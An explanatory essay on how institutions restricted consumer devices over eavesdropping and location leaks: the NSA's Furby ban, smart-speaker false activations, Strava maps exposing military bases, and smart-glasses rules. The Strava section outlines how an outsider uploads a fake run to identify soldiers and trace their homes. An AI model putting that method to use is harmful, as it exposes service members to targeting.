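The Norfolk Naval Shipyard in Portsmouth, Virginia, also banned the toy, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *A brief history of Furby* correctly reports. Snopes confuses it with the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. According to a history article from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, security staff at the Virginia yard had instructions by email to seize any Furby they saw and question its owner.

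The FAA issued a recommendation about Furbys, which many accounts misreport as a ban. David Harley's *Watching the Furby Fly (an article resurrected)* (Security Boulevard, 2024) quotes the advice that Furbys "should not be on when the plane is below 10,000 feet", which treated them like laptops and music players. Many airlines went further and had passengers remove the batteries, since the toy had no off switch.

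Hospitals had a similar worry about interference. MEL Magazine reports that a children's hospital in Scotland stopped giving Furbys to patients. Canada's health ministry instead tested one beside incubators, ventilators, pacemakers, dialysis machines and other equipment, and found no effect. Testing made more sense for hospitals than for the NSA, because a wrong guess in either direction would have affected sick children and an experiment could answer the question.

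Mental Floss' *Did the Pentagon Really Ban Furbys?* includes the Pentagon among the institutions that banned the toy. This is probably a mistake, since the Computer History Museum article *How Old Is Your Furby?* (Spicer, 2023) names only the NSA and the Virginia shipyard.

The NSA's alert went out in December 1998, but many retellings date the ban to 1999, when the press found out about it. In 1999, CBS described the policy as unclassified and newspapers printed the central passage, but Boing Boing's *Furry gleans 60 pages of NSA documents regarding department's ban on Furbies* (2024) calls the papers formerly classified.

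It is unclear how long the ban lasted. Harley writes that the NSA appears to have lifted it, but gives no source, and Now I Know's *The Spies in the Toy Box?* says that any revision went unreported. The agency may never have needed to decide whether to lift the ban, because the general rule covered the toy with or without an alert.

### Was the ban worth having?

Hampton believes NSA officials fell for an illusion made for children, and that one telephone call would have corrected their mistake. Robert Dietz, the agency's general counsel at the time, told MEL Magazine that the NSA prohibited all personal electronics and that someone could have turned a Furby into a recording device or hidden a recorder inside it. "How do we know what the Furby can and can't do?" he asked.

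These two accounts assume different ways the toy could leak information, and comparing p × L × r with C gives a different answer for each. If 200 employees each valued having a Furby at work at $5 a year, C would be $1,000 a year. This excludes the cost of telling staff about the ban, because exempting the toy would also have required a notice.

| Invented figures | The toy repeats what it overhears | Someone hides a recorder in a toy |
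|---|---|---|
| L, harm | $5 million | $500 million |
| r, share of risk removed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C, yearly cost of the ban | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Break-even chance of a leak | 1 in 4,500 a year | 1 in 250,000 a year |

In the case in the first column, an employee who had seen only the advertising might have given the toy a one-in-ten chance of really recording speech and, if it did, a one-in-a-hundred chance of repeating something secret within a year in front of someone who would pass it on. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, which is enough to justify the ban. A teardown would have cut the first chance to perhaps 1 in 10,000 and the combined chance to 1 in a million, and the ban would no longer have been worth even $1,000. Hampton is therefore right that the agency's stated reason depended on a mistake that it could easily have corrected by taking a toy apart.

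Dietz's argument does not depend on that mistake. Converting a Furby was possible. *How to Hack a Furby (and Other Talking Toys)*, a hobbyist's guide, rates the work very difficult but estimates that its method takes a weekend and $100 to $125. An employee could also hide a recorder in a lunch box, which is why r is only 0.5. But a guard who found a microphone, wires and batteries in a lunch box would be suspicious, and every Furby contained all three. If the NSA had banned other electronics but exempted the Furby, the toy would have become an obvious hiding place. A chance of 1 in 250,000 is small enough that the ban was probably worth having on this ground alone, though the result depends heavily on the invented value of L.

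Inspection would not have removed this second risk, because opening one Furby does not show whether another has been modified, and Tiger changed the design during production. The employee who thought it easier to ask people to leave their Furbys at home was right, provided that the agency made no claim about what was inside the toys.

Most of the episode's cost came from the claim about the recorder. If the email discussion, the damage-control memo, the press list and the hunt for the leaker took 200 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, they cost $12,000, or twelve times the yearly cost of the ban in the table. Some of this was foreseeable, since employees had warned that the discussion could end up in the news. Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy, told MEL Magazine that the ban was perfectly appropriate and that naming the toy may have been the mistake. A reminder that the rule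 covered electronic toys would have kept out just as many Furbys and given reporters much less to write about.

The ban does not seem to have hurt Tiger, which sold 14 million Furbies in 1999, according to HeinOnline. Years later, a man introduced himself to Hampton as the person who had got the Furby banned from the NSA, and gave him an NSA hat. Hampton thanked him for the free publicity.

If the NSA had approved the Furby by name, that approval would eventually have gone out of date, because the 2016 Furby Connect had Bluetooth. The Hustle reports that researchers found anyone within 100 feet could take over the connection and talk through the toy.

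## Smart speakers near confidential work

A smart speaker can pick up a conversation and transmit it, as the NSA wrongly suspected the Furby of doing. Its microphone and radio keep it out of classified rooms, but homes are a harder problem. People who work at home discuss clients and unclassified government business near devices that their employer did not buy and cannot inspect. By 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with its Alexa assistant, and in 2020 the pandemic sent much of the office workforce home.

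### From the microphone to the server

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy took full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. They also asked four providers for the data they had stored. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, describe a process with six steps:

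1. The microphones stay on, and the speaker keeps a short stretch of recent sound in its own memory.
2. A small program on the speaker compares the sound with the wake word, the spoken phrase that makes the assistant start recording and sending audio. It gives the sound a score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.57, no audio leaves the device.
3. If the score is higher, a light comes on and the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon, beginning about half a second before the wake word.
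4. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, it ends the transmission, usually within a second or two. Otherwise the speaker goes on sending while the server transcribes the request and prepares an answer.
5. The provider stores the recording. In 2020 Amazon and Google let customers choose to keep recordings for 3 or 18 months, and Apple kept them for up to 24 months under a random identifier.
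6. Employees or contractors may listen to some recordings and transcribe them, which helps the provider improve its software.

The owner loses control of the audio when the speaker starts sending it. Muting the microphone before then prevents a leak. Once sending starts, the second check limits how much the provider receives, but the provider already has the first seconds of audio, and the owner depends on the provider to delete them. Storage extends the exposure from seconds to months, and human review adds people who can understand what was said.

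The Echo also lowered its threshold to 0.43 when it was playing music or in a call, so someone using it as a speakerphone was more likely to set it off by mistake. It sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested the same for every other brand except Xiaomi, whose speaker seemed to upload near misses with the light off. But a lawyer absorbed in a phone call may not notice the light.

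### How often speakers activate by mistake

Some mistakes are unavoidable because the program has to recognise a word from any voice, across a room, on cheap hardware. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) explains that "Anne" would be a poor wake word because it sounds like "and", while "Anastasia" would cause fewer false alarms. A manufacturer can require a closer match, but the speaker will then miss more genuine requests.

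In 2019 and 2020, two teams measured mistaken activations of smart speakers. One team, at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows to speakers running the Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft assistants, twice in each city (Dubois, Kolcun et al., 2020, *When Speakers Are All Ears*). A camera recorded when the speakers lit up, and the team compared the footage with network traffic and with the activation logs that Amazon and Google show their customers. The team counted an activation as a mistake if the wake word did not appear in the captions within 20 seconds before or after it.

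They found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. The two worst, a Microsoft Cortana speaker and a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo", each averaged 0.40 mistaken activations per hour of television. The median activation lasted up to four seconds, depending on the speaker. On Apple's HomePod, one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough for a sentence or two. Only four activations caught on camera were missing from the logs, though in three of those cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio.

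The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95 an hour, but that is for one speaker during one show. Even 0.40 is probably too high for a single round, where the rate was probably closer to 0.2 an hour. The team counted a passage once if it set off a speaker in either of the two rounds, and most passages did so in fewer than a quarter of replays. Newspapers had already reported a preliminary estimate of 1.5 to 19 activations a day, which the team replaced after improving its analysis.

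The Bochum team tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber. It played them 13 days of audio, including television, news and the recordings that engineers use to train speech recognition, and attached a light sensor to each speaker. It replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers confirmed that nobody had said the wake word. "A lesson" set off Alexa, "OK, cool" set off Google's assistant and "a city" set off Siri. The team also used a pronouncing dictionary to find words that sound like each wake word, had a computer voice speak them, and found triggers for every speaker this way.

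The server's second check caught about half of the mistaken activations, though this varied widely by wake word. Cortana had the most, with 197, but only 8 got past Microsoft's server. "Alexa" had 99 mistaken activations.

Dividing the Bochum counts by the 312 hours of audio gives rates that can be set beside the American ones.

| Wake word | Mistaken activations per hour, Dubois and colleagues | Mistaken activations per hour, Schönherr and colleagues |
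|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| "Echo" | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| "Hey Siri" | 0.38 | 0.03 |

In both studies, the worst speakers activated by mistake every few hours, but the rates for Siri differed more than tenfold. One likely reason is that the Bochum team dropped triggers that did not work again on replay, and it found Apple's triggers among the less repeatable. The "Echo" figures also come from different generations of the Echo Dot.

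Homes are quieter than either laboratory. In 2019 the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler listened to four years of recordings that Amazon had kept from his speaker. According to Defensive Computing Checklist's *Voice Assistants*, he found dozens that the speaker should not have made, including some of sensitive conversations. That is perhaps one or two a month, although he could count only the recordings Amazon had stored.

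### What has changed since 2020

The assistants in those experiments matched requests to a fairly limited set of functions. Amazon has since moved Alexa to a large language model. According to Consumer Reports, the gradual release of the new version, Alexa+, began in March 2025, and buyers of the latest Echo devices get access automatically. There seems to be no published independent count of mistaken activations for Alexa+ or Google's newer speakers, so the 2020 rates may not hold for them.

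*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper from Samsung Research America, calls false activations "a persistent challenge" and tests a language model as a filter for them. The data, from a commercial voice assistant, included 2,358 intended activations and 1,309 unintended ones, a proportion that reflects how the test was assembled and not how often assistants make mistakes. At one setting, the language model alone caught 25 per cent of the unintended activations and wrongly blocked 11 per cent of genuine requests made in difficult conditions such as background noise. With a memory of past mistakes added, it caught 41 per cent and wrongly blocked 6.5 per cent. The results with memory are probably a little too favourable, because the test included some of the cases used to build it.

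Most unintended activations still got past the filter. It also works on a transcript, so if the assistant transcribes speech on a server, the filter would act only after the audio had left the house.

Amazon removed "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", the one setting that let some Echo speakers process speech on the device. UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers* reports that the setting was available only on three models, for US customers using English, and that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers used it. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the setting ended on 28 March 2025, and Amazon said its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud.

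Amazon moved the affected users to another setting, "Don't save recordings", which limits storage but does not stop the upload. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (The Conversation, 2025) notes that choosing this setting switches off personalisation. The speaker still detects the wake word itself, so Amazon does not receive everything people say in the room. However, a mistaken activation on those three models now sends audio to Amazon, when previously that audio could have stayed on the device.

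### Three threats

People who warn about smart speakers tend to treat three threats as one. The threats expose different amounts of speech to different people, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

| Threat | How much speech it exposes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental upload | Usually a few seconds at a time | Muting the speaker or moving it |
| The provider's staff, or a court order | Whatever the provider has stored, including deliberate requests | Deleting recordings, not saving them, opting out of human review |
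| A hacked device | Potentially everything said in the room | Security updates, unplugging the speaker or moving it |

The 2020 experiments measured only accidental uploads. An upload does little harm by itself, because the recording first goes to a computer that checks it for a command.

The provider's staff are the most likely listeners. In summer 2019 the press reported that employees of voice assistant companies were transcribing customers' recordings, and many of the companies paused the work. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Google had since begun keeping recordings only if customers opted in, and that Amazon let customers opt out of human review. The person who registered the speaker makes these choices, even when it records a lodger or a visiting colleague.

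A lawsuit in Seattle, Garner v. Amazon, is partly about that gap. *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' claims that Amazon failed to disclose that its speakers activate by mistake, and that it keeps and uses the resulting recordings. Judge Robert Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental activation, according to Top Class Actions (2026), but let some people who had never registered a device pursue wiretapping claims. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that he would not rule for Amazon on mistaken recordings, partly because it is still disputed whether those interceptions are intentional. In May 2026 the plaintiffs were trying to revive their consumer protection claim.

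Police and opposing lawyers can seek stored recordings even when the device has no fault. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that a warrant for them should specify details such as a time period and a subject. For a law firm, the practical point is that a court cannot order a provider to hand over a recording the provider never received or has already deleted.

A hacked speaker is potentially much worse, because an attacker who controls its software doesn't have to wait for the wake word. The Bochum researchers' method shows that someone could alter the software on an early Echo they owned, but it doesn't show that a stranger could do so over the internet. Nobody has a good count of how often spies or criminals take over home speakers. A false wake word in a television advertisement or online video could also set off a speaker, as Dubois and colleagues point out, but the recording would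 go to the provider rather than to whoever made the advertisement or video.

### The advice to people working at home

Some law firms restricted smart speakers early in 2020. In February, before the lockdowns, the Law Society of Ireland's *Big firm bans remote-working staff from having Alexa in room* (2020) reported that one of Ireland's five largest firms forbade home workers to be in a room with a smart speaker. In March the British firm Mishcon de Reya told staff to mute or switch off listening devices while discussing client matters, and suggested keeping them away from the workspace. Mishcon de Reya's *Joe Hancock featured in Bloomberg* (2020) confirms that the firm advised all employees on confidential calls. Hancock, who led its cybersecurity work, conceded that "perhaps we're being slightly paranoid". He worried less about Alexa than about hackers getting into cheap imitations.

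A year later, the American Bar Association gave similar advice to lawyers in general. In *Formal Opinion 498* (2021), it advised them to disable the listening function of speakers and virtual assistants while discussing client matters, unless the technology is helping them practise law. It judges a lawyer's precautions by how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure would be without them, how costly and difficult they are, and how much they interfere with the work. These factors are close to L, p and C in the break-even test.

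The measurements give a rough idea of p. A lawyer who spends four hours a day on calls beside one of the worst speakers, which activate 0.2 to 0.4 times an hour, would set it off about 175 to 350 times in a 220-day working year. Most of the uploaded clips would last a few seconds. Very few would contain both a client's name and a secret, and fewer still would reach anyone who wanted them.

The precaution is also cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak would cost the client $1 million and that moving the speaker to another room removes 90 per cent of the risk. Moving it takes five minutes, worth $5 of the lawyer's time, and losing music in the study costs another $20 a year. The move pays for itself if the yearly chance of a leak is above 1 in 36,000. Accidental uploads alone might not reach that figure, but it is a reasonable bet that the total does once stored recordings and hacked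 devices are included. Although the Irish firm's rule sounds harsher, it costs less than muting the speaker for calls, which takes 20 seconds a day, worth about $73 a year, and fails whenever the lawyer forgets.

There is less public evidence that banks gave their staff the same instruction. Claims Journal reported only that some traders were asked to work at banks' emergency backup offices. In October 2020 Julia Hoggett of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, warned banks that security for staff with inside information should be the same at home as in the office, according to Mayer Brown's *Protecting confidential information* (2020). By that standard, a bank that kept smart speakers off its trading floor would also have to keep them out of the rooms where its traders work at home. National Law Review observed that many companies had barred digital assistants from their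 offices but found such rules hard to monitor in employees' homes.

The US Army set the strictest rule in a memo of 25 May 2021, in which its chief information officer, Raj Iyer, required teleworkers to keep their workspaces free of internet-connected devices. GCN (2021) counted more than 70 types of device on the memo's list, including fitness trackers and kitchen appliances. Workers who could not keep all of these out had to remove devices that listen automatically, and turn off their personal phones or disable the phones' audio functions.

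Iyer's reasons were accidental recording, police access, marketing, theft from providers, foreign espionage and the hijacking of devices to attack other networks. The fallback rule was a sensible response to the first five where they concerned speech. Removing a connected oven that has no microphone doesn't make a phone call more private. It might protect the home network, but the worker could do that more easily by using a separate connection for work. The memo also stated that home assistants "capture and record good or bad conversations", which goes well beyond what the previous year's experiments had found.

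The Army withdrew the memo almost at once. According to FCW's *Army rolls back short-lived IoT telework policy* (2021), a spokesperson said it was not in effect and needed more staff work. The full list went too far, since it would have inconvenienced hundreds of thousands of people, in many cases for little gain. But the Army probably should have kept the rule on microphones, which would have been little trouble to follow and addressed a leak that two laboratories had measured.

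The NSA (2023) gave milder advice in its February guidance on home networks for teleworkers. As Security Magazine summarises it, home assistants are listening even when nobody is using them, an adversary who compromises one can eavesdrop, and people should limit sensitive conversations nearby. The microphone does listen continuously, but a reader could easily take this to mean constant recording. The agency bases its advice on the risk of hacking, which the experiments did not measure. This is defensible for government workers, whom a foreign intelligence service has more reason to target than most households. Keeping sensitive conversations out of the room also helps against all three threats.

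Advice about smart speakers can also overlook the phone used for a call. Most phones have an assistant with its own wake word, but the experiments in Boston, London and Bochum did not test phones. The Army's memo and the bar association's opinion both covered phones, but neither could have any effect on a speaker in the home of the person at the other end of the call.

Some people can't switch off a smart speaker during a confidential task because they need it for the task itself. Patients use voice assistants for health care at home, for example, and NIST's *Securing Smart Speakers for Home Health Care* recommends protective measures such as encrypting messages instead of telling patients to unplug the device.

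## Fitness trackers and the Strava map

Fitness trackers exposed military sites through location data that their owners uploaded on purpose, whereas smart speakers and the Furby worried security officers because of the sound they might pick up. In November 2017, Strava, whose app lets users record and share runs and bike rides, published a new world map of its users' routes. The map combined more than 1 billion activities by over 10 million people, six times as much data as the first version from 2015, according to road.cc (2017). It named nobody and showed busier paths more brightly.

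On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student of international security, wrote on Twitter that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable" on the Strava map. The Washington Post reported the story a day later (Sly 2018, *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging*). The map showed a previously unknown American base in Niger, as well as firebases and air defence positions in the Middle East, according to *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton 2026). This was a failure of operational security, which means keeping an adversary from piecing together plans or positions out of unclassified details.

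### How anonymous tracks reveal a site

Strava removed names, which gave individual runners some protection but did not protect secrets shared by a group, such as where the group lives.

Suppose a desert outpost has 150 soldiers, ten of whom use Strava. Each runs three times a week for 40 weeks, doing four laps per run just inside the 1.5-kilometre perimeter fence. That makes 1,200 runs and 4,800 laps. A single GPS track strays a few metres from the true path, but thousands of laps average out into a sharp line. In the same two years, everyone else within 20 kilometres has recorded five activities, so an outsider who scans the dark part of the map finds a bright closed loop that shows the site's size and shape. In a city park with 100,000 other runs, the same 1,200 would add about 1 per cent to the traffic, and nobody would notice them.

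Tracks that leave the loop are more dangerous. Suppose an outpost has four roads, and soldiers forgot to stop recording on 60 trips outside, 54 of them on the same road. An attacker who can mine only one road and picks at random has a one in four chance of choosing the road the soldiers take next. If the soldiers keep their habits, the map raises that chance to about nine in ten. SBS pointed out at the time that groups wanting to attack the bases already knew where some of them were, but that the map also appeared to show the routes forces took outside them.

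The method has limits. A bright loop in a dark country might be an aid agency's compound, since WGBH's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed* (2018) noted that aid workers stood out as clearly as soldiers. A satellite photograph will usually show which it is. A dark area also proves little, because the map covers only people who use Strava. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) found very little activity at the Kuzminsky firing range, a large Russian camp near the Ukrainian border that thousands of soldiers had passed through in three years. Small American bases showed up better. The map mainly exposed armies whose soldiers owned fitness trackers and shared their runs.

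### From a site to a person

To identify one of the runners, an outsider needs the app as well as the map. Many Strava users have a public profile, often under their own name. Suppose four of the ten runners at the outpost do. The outsider uploads a fake run around the perimeter. The app compares users who have covered the same stretch, so it now shows the public profiles of others who have run there. One profile has runs at the outpost from April to October, and before April its runs begin and end at a house in a garrison town. The outsider now has a name, a probable home address and the dates of a deployment.

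JNS's *Operatives use fitness app to spy on IDF soldiers* relays a 2022 Guardian report that unidentified operatives were using Strava to view Israeli soldiers' movements to secret bases. GIJN's *Running Into Open Secrets*, a guide for investigative journalists, reports fake runs at 30 bases. The case matters more than most because the operatives were apparently not reporters or researchers trying to prove a point. According to Wired, the researcher Paul Dietrich claimed in 2018 to have used public data from Strava's website to follow a French soldier home from an overseas deployment.

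### Why the existing checks missed it

The Defense Department's 2016 conditions for fitness bands dealt with secure rooms, so a soldier could meet all of them and still upload a run. The harm came from data that the devices collected outdoors and that Strava stored on its servers and then published as a map. The official who approved the room had no say over how that data was collected, stored or published.

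Testing a single band would not have revealed the risk, which came from 1,200 runs appearing together on the map. One run around a fence is an unremarkable line, and an assessor who considered it alone would rightly have put the risk near zero.

The department had enough information to anticipate this. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2017), an audit by the congressional watchdog, came out six months before Ruser's discovery. Officials told the auditors that they were particularly concerned about devices revealing the location of troops, and those from three services said their personnel did not know enough about what the devices could do. A department policy paper of December 2016 had already warned that an adversary could combine data from many connected devices to learn about deployments. Yet the main policies on operational security did not mention such devices. GAO also found that components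 were not carrying out the thorough operational security surveys that the department required at least every three years. The audit excluded the cloud services that store the data.

A more vivid warning had come in 2016, when a government contractor showed senior officers at the Joint Special Operations Command that commercially available data could trace phones from US special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area at the time. A letter from 14 members of Congress describes the episode (Wyden, 2026).

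Strava's first map had been public since 2015. It held much less data than the later one and may not have shown every outpost, but an officer who knew where the bases were could have checked in a few minutes whether they appeared on it. The military therefore under-reacted, given what it could have known, by having no rule on location features in war zones before 2018.

### The rule of August 2018

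The Pentagon's phone rule of May 2018 did little about the location tracks soldiers left overseas. On 3 August, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a second rule, the Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018), which took effect immediately. It prohibits defence personnel in designated operational areas from using location features on trackers, phones, tablets and watches, or in the software on them.

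| Place | Device | Who may allow location features | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational area | Personal | The combatant commander (the head of a regional or functional command) or a designee | A comprehensive operational security survey, based on the threat |
| Operational area | Government-issued | The same | Mission necessity, taking the security risks into account |
| Anywhere else | Either | No general ban; heads of components and local commanders set restrictions | The risks of the place and the operation, preferably sorted into tiers |

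Before allowing personal devices, a commander must carry out a survey of the kind that GAO had found the department neglecting a year earlier. Without a survey, the ban remains in place. The test for government devices is looser, presumably because the mission sometimes depends on them.

The memo does not explicitly say why it restricts a function instead of banning devices, but the reasons can be inferred. The harm came from location data, and a band with its GPS off still counts steps and measures a pulse. Banning every device that can find its position would have taken away the phones that deployed soldiers use to call home. The memo also describes the market as "rapidly evolving", much the same reason the department gave in 2016 for not listing approved bands. The example above explains why the restriction covers only certain places, since a run that reveals a desert outpost would not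 stand out among the joggers of a large town.

The approach is weak because nobody can see from the outside whether a phone's location setting is off. Even the owner may be wrong, because the setting does not always work fully. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, warned its troops about this problem in commercial products.

### The case for tolerance

Commanders had good reasons to like fitness trackers. Soldiers have to stay fit, and comparing running times with friends at home is one of the few amusements on a small outpost. The Intercept (2018) reports that the services had promoted trackers. The Navy planned a trial of wearables such as Fitbits in the Pacific Fleet and the Navy Reserve, and in 2017 the Army announced plans to issue bracelets that would let leaders follow soldiers' fitness in real time.

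The information that leaks is also often available elsewhere. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) shows that public mapping platforms reveal detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases in the Middle East. Exercise tracks add little to what an enemy can learn about the layout of a large, well-known base, but they can reveal who is there, which roads and buildings people use, and when.

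The break-even test from earlier shows how much it matters where the device is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing location features costs each soldier $50 a year in convenience and enjoyment, that an attack guided by the tracks would do $30 million of harm, and that the rule halves the risk of such an attack.

| Invented figures | Desert outpost, 150 soldiers | Home base, 5,000 soldiers |
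|---|---|---|
| C, yearly cost of the rule | $7,500 | $250,000 |
| L × r, harm the rule could prevent | $15 million | $15 million |
| Break-even chance of such an attack | 1 in 2,000 a year | 1 in 60 a year |

A chance of 1 in 2,000 is easy to believe at an outpost that insurgents regularly attack, but a chance of 1 in 60 is hard to believe at a base in Kansas. The 2018 rule, which is strict in operational areas and leaves other places to local judgement, is therefore roughly in line with the test. The result would be different for a home base that holds something an enemy badly wants to find, such as a missile submarine.

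### Exposures since 2018

In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde published StravaLeaks, an investigation of the security teams around world leaders, including the US Secret Service agents who protected Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as GIJN describes. Bodyguards often reach a hotel before the leader does, so a publicly shared run that starts there can reveal the visit in advance. The Pentagon's rule did not apply to these agents, because the Secret Service is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

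Runners can also be targets. A gunman shot and killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, on one of his routine jogs in Krasnodar. Ukrainians had blamed Rzhitsky for a missile attack that killed 23 civilians. The killer could plausibly have studied his runs on Strava, but nobody has shown this.

In March 2026 an officer on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle went for a morning jog and logged it. Reporters at Le Monde used the run to find the ship in a satellite image from the same day, according to Associated Press' *France takes appropriate measures after sailor's jogging app exposes aircraft carrier's location* (2026). The deployment was public, and the commander of the carrier group had briefed journalists by video that day. The jog revealed the ship's position, which quickly became outdated. A ship that can travel about 50 kilometres an hour is somewhere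 within 100 kilometres two hours later, an area of roughly 1 per cent of the Mediterranean. After a day it could be more than 1,000 kilometres away. An enemy with quick access to satellite images or drones could have used those first two hours to find the ship.

Newsday (2026) reported that French commands set their own level of restriction according to the threat. This resembles the American approach. The case for the strictest level is strong on a warship at sea in wartime.

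Layton, writing for LBC in 2026, reported that nearly 520 people working at sensitive military sites in Britain had shared their routes on Strava. They included 110 who had run at Faslane, the base of Britain's nuclear missile submarines, since January. Reporters traced one of them to a particular submarine. Faslane's location is public, but if several of a submarine's crew stop logging runs in the same week, an observer can guess that it has sailed. A rule limited to war zones would not cover runs at a base in Britain.

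Other apps create the same problem. The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026) reported in September that more than 30 service members could be traced through the travel app Polarsteps. A specialist found that the app's servers gave out far more data than an ordinary user could see, so users would not have found the leak by checking their own profiles carefully.

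### The rule and its observance in the Middle East

American forces in the Middle East provide the best test of the 2018 rule because they were at war with an enemy that had missiles and drones. Slayton relays an August 2026 Sky News finding that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in Central Command's area before and during the war with Iran. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, the runs paused in March and resumed in April, mostly around the barracks. In July an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers.

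No published evidence shows that Iran used the runs to choose that target, and housing on a large base is visible from space. A US official rejected claims that location tracking played a major role in the Iranian attacks, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran allegedly tracked US phones in the region during the war*.

Whether the runners broke a rule depends on the date. Under Central Command's policy of 4 December 2025, personnel were to disable location features "when not needed", with tighter restrictions as the threat level rose. A runner who wants to know the distance can easily decide that the feature is needed, so for the months before the war the fault was at least partly in the rule, which had softened the 2018 ban into advice. On 28 February 2026 the commander ordered the highest threat level, which brought the strictest controls on location. The runs that soldiers posted from April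 onwards are hard to explain except as failures to follow that order. Some of the 1,300 may not have been bound by it in the same way, such as a Navy contractor in Bahrain whom Sky News tracked from the base to a hotel that also came under attack.

Poor training probably contributed. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) found that nine of the ten parts of the department it examined did not consistently train their people on the risks of publicly accessible data. Eight did not assess the threat across all the security areas the department requires. The auditors also expected artificial intelligence to make it faster to combine scattered data into a profile, which would make each careless upload a little riskier.

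Commercial location data may be a larger leak than fitness apps. Central Command told Congress in April that it had received several reports of adversaries using such data to target or watch its troops. According to Sherman's *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (2026), this probably means data from advertising systems and data brokers. Many phone apps share their users' location along with an advertising identifier, a number that lets brokers link the points into one person's trail. Unlike Strava users, the phones' owners never choose to post anything. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample of such data from an American broker and found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany. The ban on location features in operational areas would not normally apply there.

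The services have responded by disabling the identifier on government phones, though the Air Force did so only in July 2026. Data from American bases is still for sale, and Wyden and Harrigan (2026) asked the Pentagon's inspector general in September to find out whether it comes from personal phones. In April, Central Command still allowed its personnel to carry personal phones. Reuters reported in July that its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, wanted stricter enforcement after warning that Iran was using footage from soldiers' phones to judge its strikes. In some cases, troops might have to hand in their phones, which is the kind of device ban the 2018 memo avoided.

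## Smart glasses in the US armed forces

The 2018 rule on location features covered the whole Defense Department, but each service has made its own decision about smart glasses. Most of the debate concerns the Ray-Ban and Oakley models that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. They look like ordinary glasses, but they contain a camera and microphones and connect through the wearer's phone to Meta AI, a cloud assistant. The Air Force has forbidden airmen to wear them in uniform since January 2026. The Army has been testing them for vehicle repairs.

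### One device, several rules

The Air Force announced its rule on 9 January in *Air Force announces updates to dress and appearance regulation*. A single sentence in the update forbids mirrored lenses and "smart glasses with photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities" in uniform. The Air Force gave no security reason at first, but four weeks later a spokesperson told Military Times that the purpose was operational security.

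The rule covers any glasses with AI, even without a camera. It does not cover glasses with only a microphone and a speaker, but the same update limits the use of Bluetooth devices in uniform mostly to official duties. The announcement mentions no official-duty exception for smart glasses, so an Air Force unit wanting to copy the Army's trial would presumably need a waiver. It is unclear whether the rule binds the Space Force, which belongs to the same military department. ClearanceJobs reported that it does, while DefenseScoop described the Space Force's policy separately and mentioned only a rule on Bluetooth.

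The commander of the 104th Fighter Wing extended the ban to civilian staff and to service members out of uniform, according to *Meta AI Glasses* (Thayer, 2026). The wing flies from Barnes Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts and was converting to the F-35 stealth fighter. Dana Thayer, whose claims about constant recording and cloud storage came up earlier, is the wing's chief of information protection.

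The Navy and Marine Corps have no rule that names smart glasses. According to Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform*, the Navy bars Bluetooth and hands-free devices in uniform unless official duties require them, and lets the commanding officer decide on the use of communication devices where operational security is a concern. Marine commanders may restrict any device that stores, records or transmits data. The Army allows the glasses if they meet its appearance standards and its personal device policy, which local commanders can adjust.

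When DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon was considering a ban for all the services, a spokesperson acknowledged the question but did not answer by the deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a department-wide rule by early December 2026.

### What the glasses send to Meta

What leaves the glasses depends on which function the wearer uses.

| What happens | What leaves the glasses | Where it goes, and for how long | Who else may see or hear it |
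|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer takes a photo or video | The photo or video | The wearer's phone; also Meta's servers for 30 days if the wearer has turned on cloud storage | Nobody, according to Meta, unless the wearer shares it |
| The wearer speaks to Meta AI | A recording, which Meta transcribes | Meta's servers, for up to a year | Trained reviewers, who hear the voice at an altered pitch |
| The glasses mistake another sound for the wake word | A snippet of sound, and sometimes a picture | Meta's servers; Meta deletes the sound within 90 days of detecting the mistake | Possibly the same reviewers, and contractors who label pictures |
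| The wearer asks Meta AI about something in view | A picture | Meta's servers | Contractors who label pictures |
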